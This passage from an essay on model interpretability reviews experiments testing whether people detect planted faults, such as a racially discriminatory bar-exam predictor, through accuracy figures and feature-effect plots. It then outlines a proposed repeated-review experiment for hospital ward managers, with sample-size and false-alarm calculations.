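Accurate information can also hide a fault if it is about something other than the fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 crowd workers a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Predicting success for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate, so the model's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it sounds.

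One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and the real results of similar candidates. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

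Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance and did not show feature effects. Changing one input at a time would have revealed that the model used race and gender, but only for some candidates. For a Black man, changing either race or gender turns the prediction from failure to success. For a white woman, neither change affects the prediction, because the model also predicts success for a Black woman and a white man. A user who tried the sliders only on the white woman's profile would conclude that the model ignored race and gender.

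*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with no explanation.

Some users may miss faults because they misread the plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested how well 25 people could read the effect of hour of day in a model of bicycle hire. They answered 54% of questions correctly when each interaction appeared as separate curves, and 34% when it appeared as one main curve with coloured grids. The researchers didn't balance the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the gap. Even with separate curves, people got nearly half the questions wrong, although 13 of the 25 described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning.

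### Who has acted on a feature effect?

The clearest cases of people acting on what they saw in a model come from outside these experiments and involve people who could change the model. In Münster, the physicians on Hegselmann and colleagues' team worked alongside the model's developer, so they could have a curve removed as soon as they agreed it was unacceptable. They did this before anyone used the model for decisions about patients.

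The pneumonia researchers could also choose a different model after seeing the rule about asthma. The researcher who found flat lines in the What-If Tool could trace them to a bug in the company's own code. That model was already in production, but the researcher was a machine-learning specialist.

A ward manager with a purchased model has less power to act. The manager can ignore a prediction and perhaps stop using the model for one purpose on one ward. Switching the model off usually takes a decision by the committee or department head accountable for it, and only the vendor can retrain it. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert because of spurious alarms rather than a feature effect.

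Experiments leave out the practical difficulty of dropping a model. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants what they would recommend, but nobody had to persuade a vendor, find a replacement or explain to colleagues why a familiar number was no longer on the screen. A ward manager who would rate the model 2 out of 5 in a survey might still keep using it at work.

### What carries over to a hospital or bank

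The experiments differ in whether participants saw feature effects and in whether such effects could have revealed the fault.

| Fault | Did participants see feature effects? | What the effects would show |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bathrooms priced too high | Yes, as coefficients | $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there are |
| Pneumonia predicted for everyone aged 80 or over | No, they saw heatmaps | A jump at 80, if age is a named input |
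| Some ages replaced with 38 | Yes, as curves or SHAP plots | A spike at 38 |
| Loans favour men | Yes, in one group of six | A gap between men and women who are otherwise alike |
| Every Black man fails the bar exam | No | A changed prediction, but only for some candidates |
| Dog breeds recognised by the background | No, they saw heatmaps and other image explanations | Nothing, because the model has no named features |

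The studies of image models provide little evidence about how users read feature effects. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but the viewer still has to guess what in those parts mattered. A curve for age is already labeled with the feature and its unit. The clinicians' failure with heatmaps therefore does not prove that they would also miss a jump in the age curve at 80.

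The remaining studies, of the apartments, the census model and the loan model, are not very encouraging. Seeing coefficients made people slightly worse at pricing odd apartments, most data scientists accepted the spike in the census model, and people who saw the curves for the loan model perceived the least bias. But the participants were members of the public, or specialists in machine learning rather than in wages or lending, and nobody had asked them to write down the effects they expected. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on a plot alone, but they are weaker evidence about a ward manager who has already filled in a sheet of expected effects.

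Experts might do better because they know what to expect. But they might also be better at inventing reasons for a strange curve, as the physicians in Münster noticed themselves doing. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had plenty of relevant knowledge, but the biased model still lowered their accuracy.

Using a model for longer could also make people either more or less likely to notice that it is bad. Participants in a single session have no history with the model and know they are being tested. Over several months, a ward manager sees patients go home earlier than predicted, which is evidence no participant had. But the manager also sees hundreds of predictions that cause no trouble, and may stop looking closely.

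Most of the planted faults were also there from the start. A model that was right last year but is wrong now is a different problem, because its curves may have passed an earlier review. Apart from the question about 1994 data, these experiments didn't test whether people can tell that a once-correct effect is out of date.

### An experiment on repeated review

A better test for the ward manager's situation would ask people who know a field to review the same model several times. Suppose researchers recruit ward managers from many hospitals and replay three years of a length-of-stay model's history as six half-yearly reviews. At each review, all participants receive recent accuracy figures and a page of ward news, and a randomly chosen half also receive the model's current and previous feature effects. All participants write down what they expect before choosing whether to keep the model,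 restrict its use, ask for an investigation or stop using it.

Some participants would review a model that stays sound throughout. For the others, a fault would begin at a review chosen at random:

- Emergency patients start to go home a day sooner, and the ward news mentions a new discharge route among other items.
- A software update makes every emergency patient reach the model as elective.
- The vendor retrains the model on a mixture of old and new patients, so the emergency effect is wrong for both.

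Only retraining would change the curves. With the discharge route, participants would have to connect the news with an unchanged curve. With the software update, the curves would look normal and might even falsely reassure participants. Results for each fault should be kept separate, since an average could hide a benefit for one fault and harm for another.

The researchers would record how many reviews pass before a participant acts, and whether the participant's reason names the right feature. Someone who rejects the model because they dislike computers has not detected a problem with it. It would also help to give a third group curves from a different model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, used a similar method, shuffling the contributions of the features in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If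 ward managers were as confident with the wrong curves as with the right ones, they would probably not be reading the curves closely.

Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If 40% of participants act in time without the curves and 60% do with them, the difference would be about twice its standard error with 50 people in each group. With about 95 in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

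False alarms matter as much as detection, because most models are presumably sound at most reviews. Suppose a fault is present at 10 of 200 reviews. If seeing feature effects raises the share of faults that users catch from 40% to 60%, they catch 6 faults instead of 4. If it also raises the share of sound models that users question from 10% to 20%, false alarms increase from 19 to 38. Catching two more faults is worth 19 more false alarms if users respond to an alarm by phoning the vendor, but not if they switch off a useful model. An experiment that lets users only "keep" or "reject" a model can't distinguish between these responses.

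Replayed reviews still lack real patients, colleagues and vendors. A trial on working wards would include them, but planting faults in a model that affects patients would be unethical, so the researchers would have to wait for faults to arise. A trial of 100 wards, each holding two reviews a year, would yield about 10 faults a year if there were a fault at one review in 20. Collecting 50 faults for each of two groups would take ten years.
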